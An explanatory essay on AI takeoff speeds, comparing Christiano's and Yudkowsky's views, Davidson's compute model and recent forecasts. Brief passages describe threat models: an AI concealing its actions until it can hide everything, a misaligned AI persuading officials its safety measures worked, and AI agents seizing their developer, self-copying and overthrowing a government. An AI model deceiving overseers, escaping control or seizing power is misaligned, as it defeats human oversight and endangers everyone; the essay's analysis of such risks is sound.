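# Preparing for the disruptive years before transformative AI

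## What the hypothesis says and how takeoff speed is measured

Many people who work on artificial intelligence expect it to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some of them also expect AI to be very powerful before it is incredibly powerful, and think that very powerful AI would be enough to upset economies, politics and daily life for some years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew this distinction in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) and expected the most capable systems to arrive in a world "where crazy stuff is already happening". People informally call the years of accelerating change that may come before superintelligence "crazy times". A plainer name is the disruptive interval.

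If there is such an interval, some of the hardest problems will arise while AI is still too weak to solve them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that some challenges will come before any superintelligence that people could trust to help. These challenges will also leave human institutions far less time to respond than they normally take. Whether to expect such an interval depends on "takeoff speed", a term people have used in at least six different ways.

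### The basic terms

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defines transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It gives three ways AI could qualify. AI systems might be able to do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then transforms the world. They might be able to do the tasks involved in most full-time jobs, or in jobs that account for more than half of the world's wages, for about what human workers cost. Or an AI-based technology, such as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself cause the transition. AI could qualify without having a humanlike mind. For example, a system that read the scientific literature, formed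 hypotheses and designed experiments might count as transformative even if it were very poor at many other tasks.

Karnofsky meant the comparison with the Industrial Revolution literally. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people took it to mean a "fourth industrial revolution", a term that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale of the Industrial Revolution, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

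Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all intellectual work, though many people use the term for less. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is lower than matching specialists in every field. It scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner has collected other definitions. OpenAI has used two, one of which is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The AI researcher François Chollet defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns skills that were absent from its training data. A system can meet one definition and fail another because AI's abilities are jagged, meaning strong at some tasks and weak at closely related ones. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* mentions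 that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, called OpenAI's o3 model a "jagged AGI". In 2026, other serious people still thought AGI was a decade or more away.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, described the practical result in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She was on a conference panel in New York when the moderator asked whether AI that can do everything humans can do was more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten or so panellists raised their hands. A few questions later, eight out of ten said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. The two answers are hard to reconcile, and when Cotra pressed the panellists, they fell back on a weaker idea of AGI that more or less existed already.

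Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI that is vastly more capable or that transforms the world. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, calling them slow if they last decades or centuries, moderate if they last months or years, and fast if they last minutes, hours or days. The "slow takeoff" in most current arguments would last a few years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

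### Slow takeoff as a growth rate

The newer sense comes from Christiano, who used growth in world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, rather than calendar time. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling. In a fast takeoff, no four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling.

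The four-year period in which output doubles must end before the one-year doubling begins. If the two could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubled would fall within a four-year period in which output also at least doubled, as long as it did not shrink over the other three years.

To turn doublings into ordinary growth rates, suppose output grows by a fraction g each year. After T years it is (1 + g)^T times its starting size. Set that equal to 2, take logarithms of both sides, and solve for T:

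doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

ln is the natural logarithm, and g is 0.03 for growth of 3%. At that rate, the formula gives 0.693 / 0.0296, or a little over 23 years.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | about the present pace |
| 6.6% | 11 years | the best year since 1961, if it had gone on |
| 9% | 8 years | |
| 19% | 4 years | the doubling that must come first in a slow takeoff |
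| 41% | 2 years | |
| 100% | 1 year | the doubling that must come later |

The world's current growth rate is near the top of the table. The International Monetary Fund expected growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Trading Economics' *World Full Year GDP Growth* gives an average of 3.46% a year from 1961 to 2024, with a high of 6.6% in 1964. World Bank data support the 1964 figure. Output per head rose 4.4% that year (FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World*) and the population rose 2.1% (FRED's *Population Growth for World*), which compound to 6.6%.

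So a slow takeoff needs growth nearly three times as fast as the best year in that record, averaged over four years.

### Why "slow" misleads

In Christiano's account, a "slow takeoff" means larger effects sooner, because weaker AI systems already change the world a great deal. Newcomers who hear the term will probably picture nearly the reverse, a gentle process that leaves everyone time to adjust.

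Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the sudden-leap view, pointed out in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange, that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects later, counting from today, than people who expect a sudden leap. The effects come "earlier" only relative to the date when superintelligence comes within reach, and the two camps disagree about that date too. He is right, which narrows the claim to one about sequence. In a slow takeoff, great disruption comes before superintelligence, whatever year either arrives.

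The word "slow" confuses even specialists. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people use "slow" to mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date because developers would use each generation of AI to help build the next. If AI instead arrived in one jump, it would contribute little to AI development until close to the end. The essay proposes "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements. One reader suggested naming the unit, as in a months-long or a decades-long takeoff, which would have prevented much of the confusion.

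Tom Davidson, who models takeoff, also thinks "slow" is a misnomer. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still dangerously steep. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

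### Three clocks

Davidson measures takeoff speed by how quickly AI capabilities advance, while Christiano measures it by how quickly world economic output grows. A third measure falls between these two.

The capability clock measures AI itself by which tasks it can do and how well it does them. Bostrom's calendar definition also uses this clock, and its weakness is that its endpoints, "human-level" and "superintelligent", are hard to define precisely.

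Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes progress in physical technology as a better measure. The baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft over roughly the past 20 years. Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the people in those fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would then make in each calendar year. An answer of one means that progress has not sped up, while an answer of 100 means that a decade brings a thousand years' worth of new technology. The question is useful because people can disagree about it without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

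The remaining measure of takeoff speed is economic output, which Christiano uses in his definition. Statisticians already track it, but people disagree about whether it captures what matters about AI.

AI capabilities can improve rapidly for years before world economic growth changes much. Suppose the part of the world economy driven by AI doubles every year, starting from a thousandth of the total, while everything else grows at 3%. In the first year, the whole economy grows by 3.1%. After three years, the AI-driven part is eight times its original size, but world growth is still an unremarkable 3.7%. After five years, that part is 32 times its original size and growth has reached 5.6%, still below the 1964 rate. Growth passes 19% only after eight years. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes the general point that AI can advance gradually as a technology and still have no major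 effect on the economy until it is almost transformative. Someone watching only the growth figures would see a sudden takeoff, even though someone watching the AI would have seen it coming for years.

The gap could be even wider if AI companies use their best systems mostly to build better AI. One commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term* thought that if AI improves itself quickly through software alone, the world economy would probably not reach even 25% annual growth before AI was very superhuman. Such a takeoff might pass through every intermediate stage of capability in order and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

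### Three views of the coming years

According to the 80,000 Hours interview, informed people's forecasts of AGI's effect on economic growth range from an extra 0.3 percentage points to a peak rate of 1,000% a year or more. At 1,000%, output would double about every three and a half months. Cotra sorts the opinions into slow takeoff, fast takeoff and no takeoff, which correspond to three quite different pictures of the next decade or two.

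**Disruption comes first, over several years.** In this scenario, called slow takeoff, AI speeds up the development of better AI, but this feedback loop accelerates gradually because it depends on chip factories, robots and the rest of the physical supply chain. People see the physical signs before AI can do all of science on its own, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years of that point. The disruptive interval is part of this scenario. Someone can expect slow takeoff without being certain of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, who holds this view, gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

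**A sudden leap comes with little warning.** Daily life and economic growth stay fairly ordinary until AI fully automates AI research. Within months, AI far surpasses any human. Physical technology barely advances during those months, but then it advances by centuries in months, weeks or days. In 2021 Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the moment AI killed everyone.

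**AI spreads slowly, over decades.** AI speeds up research modestly, or only keeps progress from slowing, and firms and governments take 50 or 100 years to absorb it. Growth in the richest economies stays near 2% a year, perhaps half a point higher. Cotra calls this no takeoff, and suspects that many who hold the view also expect AGI very soon, in some mild sense, but don't expect it to change very much.

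## Disruption comes first, over several years

The case for a disruptive interval starts from the fact that people usually build a mediocre version of a technology before an excellent one. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky that the AI revolution would be gradual. Astral Codex Ten describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in that debate, and Christiano's 2018 essay used the fact that mediocre versions come first to make an argument about growth.

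### From a worse version to faster growth

Suppose a developer can build AI powerful enough to double world output in a year. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version is easier to build, so someone will probably have built it already. The worse version would make the economy grow almost as fast, and give its owners almost as much military power, as the better one.

Competition makes it unlikely that everyone would leave the worse version unused. If it is profitable to raise a certain sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly profitable for someone to raise half as much to train a system that could only transform it. That system would have earned them enormous profits for six months. Military rivals have the same incentive to spend less and move earlier. So Christiano expected AI that could produce about 50% growth a year to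 come before AI that could produce 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades. At 50% growth a year, world output would double in about 20 months.

Transformative AI may arrive without slightly worse versions coming first. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains far less than human achievements differ from chimpanzee ones, and Yudkowsky thinks AI could jump in the same way. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, and would make such an easy change as soon as they found it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products but goes years without a sales department. He concludes that the chimpanzee analogy should not count for much. That seems right, but it only removes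 one piece of evidence for a jump and doesn't establish that AI will improve smoothly.

Christiano similarly argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. On Alexander's reading, AI research already combines human and machine labour, and the human hours needed for each breakthrough will shrink gradually. They will be close to zero for a while before they reach it, so removing the last of them won't change much.

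If all this holds, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that is already strange, and its developer will face rivals who also have strong AI. Christiano thought that many people were instead planning for a world much like that of 2018, in which one developer was about to gain a decisive advantage. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains that in a slow takeoff, people can see the change coming, test AI systems slightly below human level, and involve governments. But no single developer controls the outcome, so it makes sense to spend less effort on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on being able to steer governments and companies. This world is not obviously safer, and one commenter Alexander quotes found it more frightening because the strategic situation could change before anyone managed to carry out a plan.

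### Christiano's side of the 2021 debate

When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021, Christiano tried to spell out what his view implied for particular fields. He expected AI's output in a field to approach human output gradually and eventually match it. After that, he thought the useful question was how long AI would take to double its impact, and he answered about a year rather than weeks.

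He applied the same idea to AI research. At some point AI makes the whole field, people and machines together, move twice as fast. Each later doubling in speed might then take half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + ... months, which never exceeds 24. Research would accelerate violently, but people would be able to see the acceleration begin.

One of Yudkowsky's favourite counterexamples was AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that leapt past earlier Go programs. Christiano attributed this leap to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had been setting the pace. He put spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year and on hardware research at roughly $100 billion, and expected spending to reach trillions before transformative AI arrived. He argued that in a field with that much money, someone will already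 have found most of the big, cheap improvements. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total investment rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, and of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined at 10–20%. He had used four-year and one-year doublings to define a fast takeoff because he thought one that met this definition would break any plausible historical precedent. The research group AI Impacts then found two apparent precedents in estimates of output from around the agricultural revolution. Christiano conceded the point, though he distrusted the data. According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave his side 69% after the debate, about four points less than before it.

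Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree to bet on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. In 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano had said that a win for Yudkowsky would be worth one bit of credit, which is about what a forecaster deserves for giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other forecaster gave it.

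But the result is little evidence about the shape of takeoff. *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had expected to treat a gold medal mainly as evidence that powerful AI would come sooner.

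### A mechanism with a number attached

Christiano's argument gives an order of events and a rough duration, but doesn't explain why the disruption should last years. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built a model that does, and used it to forecast about three years from 20% automation to 100%. The percentages are the share of all cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate, weighted by the tasks' economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and working methods, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies of the AI the work needs. Cognitive tasks include the thinking parts of physical jobs such as plumbing.

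The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as driverless cars, could account for 5%, while AI that could do 50% might already be transforming the world. The world produces about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of that goes to workers, so at 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

In the model, AI automates tasks in order of difficulty. Davidson borrows a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which a rising tide slowly floods a landscape of human skills. What raises the tide is the "effective compute" in the largest training run, the process that produces a new AI system:

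effective compute = money spent × computation per dollar × efficiency of the software

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so doubling either has the same effect. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to perform every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

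The evidence for that figure is weak. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, took about 300 times as much compute as training its predecessor GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which gives 300 × 300, or 90,000. Comparisons of brain size with intelligence, in humans and animals, suggest a gap nearer 100. The gap also shrinks if it is hard to automate part of a job without redesigning the whole job, because AI might then need nearly all of a worker's abilities before it could take over even a fifth of the work.

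The model goes beyond projecting spending by including a feedback loop. As AI automates tasks, it does more of the research on software and chips, and it also grows the economy, which pays for larger training runs. People also invest more once they see what AI is worth. Davidson assumed that this "wake up" comes when AI can automate about 6% of tasks.

### One pass through the model

A simplified version shows how the loop shortens the time to full automation. AI starts out able to do 20% of tasks, and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds another 20 percentage points, so AI reaches 100% after four such increases, or 10,000 times the initial effective compute. Davidson estimated that rising human investment alone would deliver a tenfold increase about every two years, so going from 20% to 100% without help from AI would take about eight years.

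AI's help speeds up research. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and get through twice as much. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies the work done by at least 1 / (1 − x). The last column divides two years by the speed-up at the start of each step.

| Effective compute, compared with the start | Share of tasks AI can do | Speed-up of research | Time to the next tenfold increase |
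|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 40% | 1.67 | 1.2 years |
| 100 | 60% | 2.5 | 0.8 years |
| 1,000 | 80% | 5 | 0.4 years |
| 10,000 | 100% | | |

The total falls by half, to four years. The first two steps take 2.8 years and the last two only 1.2, so someone who judged the pace by the first two would expect the last two to take much longer than they do.

This calculation uses the smallest speed-up. AI companies could run many more AI workers than the number of people they replace, and Davidson's best guess at the upper limit of the speed-up is the cube of the figures in the table. At that limit, the crossing takes about 1.6 years. On the other hand, the calculation ignores that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, and it applies the speed-up to spending as well as to research.

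Davidson's full model includes these complications. With his best guess for every input, human investment alone would take about 12 years to cross the gap, and automation cuts this to about five. He then ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs, and the median fell to about three years, partly because the gap was smaller in many of them and AI research was easier to automate than other work in some. Crossing the gap took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. After allowing for what the model leaves out, Davidson kept three years as his median but widened the range, giving a 10% chance to less than about four months and a 10% chance to more than 20 years.

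Davidson expected clearly superhuman AI within another year because full automation would supply enough AI workers to increase software research effort more than tenfold. Software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year, so he thought the next doubling might take a month or less. This depends on extra research effort continuing to produce software improvements.

The simulations also project world output, so they can be compared with Christiano's definition. Five years before full automation, the median doubling time for world output is 8.4 years. Two years before, it is 2.4 years, and one year before, it is about eight months. Interpolating roughly between these figures suggests that output would grow by 75–90% in the four years before its first one-year doubling began. A slow takeoff requires 100%, so Davidson's median results fall just short of Christiano's definition. Davidson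 thinks the model's growth rates are too high, because it assumes AI is deployed without delay.

### What later models changed

The most important input in Davidson's analysis is the compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task. His median estimate was 10^36 operations using 2020 software. When he reran the simulations with a median of about 10^31, the typical takeoff shrank from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

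*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI investment and economic growth feed each other, keeps effective compute and the gap but replaces other parts of Davidson's model, including the investment assumptions he called "hacky". In GATE, an imaginary planner decides each year how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, research and ordinary capital, to maximize the value of consumption over time. The planner invests more when the expected returns from AI are large, so the model doesn't have to assume a moment when people wake up to AI's potential.

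GATE also adds some friction. Expanding the chip supply quickly costs extra, which limits how fast it can grow. Davidson assumed that displaced workers move immediately to tasks AI can't do. GATE's users can choose that assumption or the opposite one, that displaced workers leave the labour force permanently. Users can also make the model's investors unsure whether automation will ever be complete, which tends to reduce investment.

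Even so, the results are dramatic. Epoch AI reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode reviewing the model, highlighted the most startling result, which is that the world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in GATE's default scenario. A jump to that rate from about 3% the year before is very hard to believe.

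One likely reason is that the model's planner counts all the benefits of research to society, whereas a real company captures only some of them. *GATE* warns that this could bias its results substantially upwards, and includes an optional correction. Epoch AI says the model is for qualitative insight, not precise forecasts. Used that way, it supports the conclusion that if AI can replace most labour, the incentive to invest in it is enormous, and ordinary economic frictions don't automatically stop growth from accelerating.

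Other economic models predict much slower growth. RAND, a policy research organisation, compared AI that fully replaces workers with AI that only assists them. Full replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, with a median of 2.6. RAND treats this as an upper bound because it assumes that developers make advanced AI safe and deploy it successfully. Even on top of ordinary growth, that is far below the 19% a year needed to double the economy in four years. Davidson and GATE could also underestimate growth, since both leave out AI's effect on research outside AI and computing.

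### Precursors have to be in use

Christiano's argument gives good reason to think that weaker versions of transformative AI will exist first. But they will disrupt the world first only if people use them widely before something stronger arrives, and that could easily fail to happen. In the simplified pass through Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in four years. If firms need five years to put a new ability to work, they will still be adopting the 20% version when AI can already do every task.

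Davidson expected the gap between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the economy and AI being able to kill everyone to be many years shorter than his model implies. He thought it was "plausibly negative", meaning that the danger could come before the economic disruption, the reverse of the hypothesis.

Christiano replied that delays will shrink as AI improves. Today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be fast, so AI of intermediate power should take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky objected that regulation would keep most useful applications off the market. Christiano answered with a list of things AI could help make, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and said the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them. He added that not everyone would need to take part. Google alone was already about 1% of the American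 economy, he said, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10–20%.

Adoption will probably be quickest inside the AI industry. Davidson expected only short delays in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and don't have to win over distrustful customers. If so, Christiano could be right that the leading developer will have strong rivals, but wrong that the world will already look strange by then. Several developers could have very strong AI, each using it to build the next system, while hospitals, law firms and most households carried on much as before. Christiano also said he would expect a fast takeoff if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

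He later suggested using revenue as an ongoing test. Suppose someone who expects a sudden leap thinks that the yearly revenue of general AI systems before takeoff could peak anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Reaching $1 billion rules out the first two steps, and reaching $100 billion rules out the first four. A person who began with even odds between a sudden leap and a slow takeoff should then lower the probability of a sudden leap to 40% at the first milestone and 25% at the second.

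One critic argued that believing in a sudden leap implies nothing about how much money weaker AI will make. It might become as valuable as the internet and then level off, with the leap coming later from a different kind of system. Christiano accepted that someone could consistently hold this view, but asked why revenue would level off just above what AI was already earning and just below the point where it transformed the world. Christiano has the stronger argument as long as the critic won't say where the plateau is. Revenue is also a better guide here than test scores, because it shows that people are paying for AI, not merely that the AI exists.

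## A sudden leap with little warning

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky based his case for a sudden leap only partly on regulatory barriers. He also thought that the most important abilities would have almost no effect until they were nearly complete.

### Why growth could stay ordinary

Yudkowsky's favourite example was vaccines. Scientists could already design one in a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it took years. AI that cut the design time to an hour would save less than a day. Flawless machine translation would not remove the barriers to trade and migration either, most of which have nothing to do with language. Governments that wanted to double output could let people build more houses and move freely between countries, but they forbid both. He expected them to treat house-building AI the same way.

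Yudkowsky thought this resistance stopped small improvements and let through only very large ones. E-gold was already illegal, so an online currency 10% better would have failed too. Bitcoin succeeded by holding off regulators long enough to become enormous. He thought AI might likewise add little to output until it was capable enough to bypass governments altogether, and AI that capable could also end the world. He imagined that the company responsible would have the technology for a true self-driving car, but that everyone would die a few years before regulators would have approved it.

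The way statisticians measure output could hide even more of AI's effect. One commenter on the debate pointed out that measured world output depends on the basket of goods used to adjust for prices. Suppose a basket costs $100, with half spent on goods that AI makes ten times cheaper and half on goods it doesn't affect. The price falls to $55, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI instead makes the first half 10,000 times cheaper, the price falls to just over $50 and the money buys twice as much. Those goods are a thousand times cheaper than in the first case, but measured output is only about 10% higher. Real statisticians update the basket as people's spending shifts, so the numbers would differ. Still, if Yudkowsky is right about regulation, housing and medicine would stay expensive and take up much of the basket.

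Yudkowsky's view of what AI companies could earn has held up less well than his view of the wider economy. When Christiano described AI revenue and research spending in the trillions, Yudkowsky called it "pretty darn prohibited" under his own model. He thought large profits were possible mainly where regulators had little reach, as with coding assistants or romantic chatbots. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. World output is still growing at about 3% a year. Yudkowsky said that if it grew by 10% in a year, clearly because of AI, he would count that against his view and regard it as the beginning of Christiano's scenario.

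### Abilities that pay off all at once

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI would probably exist first, but he denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. No earlier company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and a tenth of its market value. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

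He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits can cause others to split. If every 1,000 splits cause 999 more, the reaction is about 22,000 times weaker after 10,000 generations, but if they cause 1,001 more, it is about 22,000 times stronger. A difference of about 0.2% determines whether the reaction fades or grows. AI that improves AI might cross a similar threshold, where improvements stop petering out and start building on each other.

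The comparison is less useful for judging speed. A generation in a nuclear reactor lasts a fraction of a second, while a generation of AI research might take weeks or months. If every 1,000 splits cause 1,001 more, the reaction needs about 700 generations to double, which would take nearly 60 years at one generation a month. A fast takeoff requires the multiplier to rise well above one or the generations to become very short. Christiano objected on different grounds, arguing that if one system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first. Yudkowsky thought the earlier system could easily be below the threshold for self-sustaining improvement and never reach superintelligence.

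An AI's ability to conceal its actions could also create a threshold. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, since its operators would catch it if it didn't, but that reason disappears once it is certain it can hide everything. Its operators would get no warning, because they would see good behaviour right up to the change, and Yudkowsky expected them to be pleased with it.

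Yudkowsky also suspected that the decisive system would be an odd prototype, built away from where most of the money was going, as the first aeroplane and the first atomic pile were. Christiano answered that if a world-ending system could appear without warning, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. Yudkowsky could blame regulation for their absence, but this makes his view hard to test because it allows almost any sequence of events before the end, including years of steady progress.

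### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks economic growth is the wrong thing to watch, however well statisticians measure it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026 that held up surprisingly well, joined OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. He thinks the moment that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come when a dangerous system goes into use, when its training finishes, or years before either.

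Advances in AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but probably through different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why the abilities and the delays would match. Kokotajlo listed many ways for the point of no return to come first:

- One AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction. Automating ordinary jobs takes AI that is cheaper than the workers.
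- Speeding up the world economy means designing products, testing them and building factories. Politics and war can move faster, and Hernán Cortés needed only two years to conquer Mexico.
- A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, might only have to convince officials that its safety measures had worked and that the critics were paranoid.
- Rival powers might hoard their best AI, so that it never reaches the market.

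Such a takeoff could even count as slow under Christiano's definition, which requires world output to double over four years before it doubles in one. Kokotajlo imagined an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought and quickly neutralises everyone who might stop it. This settles the outcome before output starts doubling, but the AGI is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so the four-year doubling still comes first.

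Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output seemed to be on the same path it had followed since antiquity. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo conceded that the history supported him less than he had thought, but the argument about different abilities and delays doesn't depend on this precedent.

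### Short timelines leave no room for a slow takeoff

The sooner AGI arrives, the less time weaker AI has to double the economy. In a forum comment on the debate, Kokotajlo reasoned that if AGI came in 2030, Christiano's view implied that world output would be doubling in 2029, after already doubling between 2025 and 2028. If output grew by 3.1% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028 to complete the first doubling.

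Kokotajlo said that Christiano and Cotra had noticed the same conflict and had mostly concluded that AGI was unlikely within ten years, while he had mostly concluded that takeoff would not be slow. He also remembered Christiano saying that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

Christiano's own dates have since moved a long way. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. For world output to double over the four years ending in late 2027, it would have to grow by more than 80% in the final year. Takeoff could still meet Christiano's definition if superintelligence took several years to double output, but then most of the economic disruption would come after superintelligence. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*,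 summarises the kind of disaster Christiano now fears, in which a swarm of AI agents takes control of the company that built it, copies itself onto outside computers and eventually overthrows the US government. The takeover of the company would not show up in any economic statistic.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how a leap could happen inside a few companies. The leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can do AI research. Its systems take over the coding and later the research, and each one speeds up work on the next. OpenBrain keeps its strongest systems for its own use, so the public judges AI by weaker products. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the result as a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027.

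Kokotajlo and his co-authors have moved their actual forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo said they had expected things to take longer than in the scenario even when they published it. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo's own median for fully automated coding was late 2029, and by April he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August the group judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

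The November revision was much larger. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7 times, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. They now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down. Neither is a solid basis for any particular date, because the forecasts have changed so much within a year.

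The step from automated AI research to AI that is good at everything is also disputed. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. Progress in other fields might have to wait for data that AI companies can't easily collect. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Even Erdil's estimate is high enough to justify planning for a sudden leap.

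### Warnings that are not economic

People who expect a disruptive interval can accept that growth may stay ordinary and still expect plenty of warning, because cyberattacks, political fights and fear of losing jobs can all come before AI raises output. In *AI 2027* itself, junior programmers are struggling to find work by late 2026 and 10,000 people join a protest in Washington. Kokotajlo agreed with a commenter that AI companies' share prices were a better signal than world output. His preferred definition of a slow takeoff includes smaller failures that people can learn from, and widespread alarm about AI.

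Some of this is already visible. In December 2026, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that US security agencies had issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Two weeks earlier, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted another weekly rise in computer failures, some because AI overloaded systems and some because hurried security fixes crashed them.

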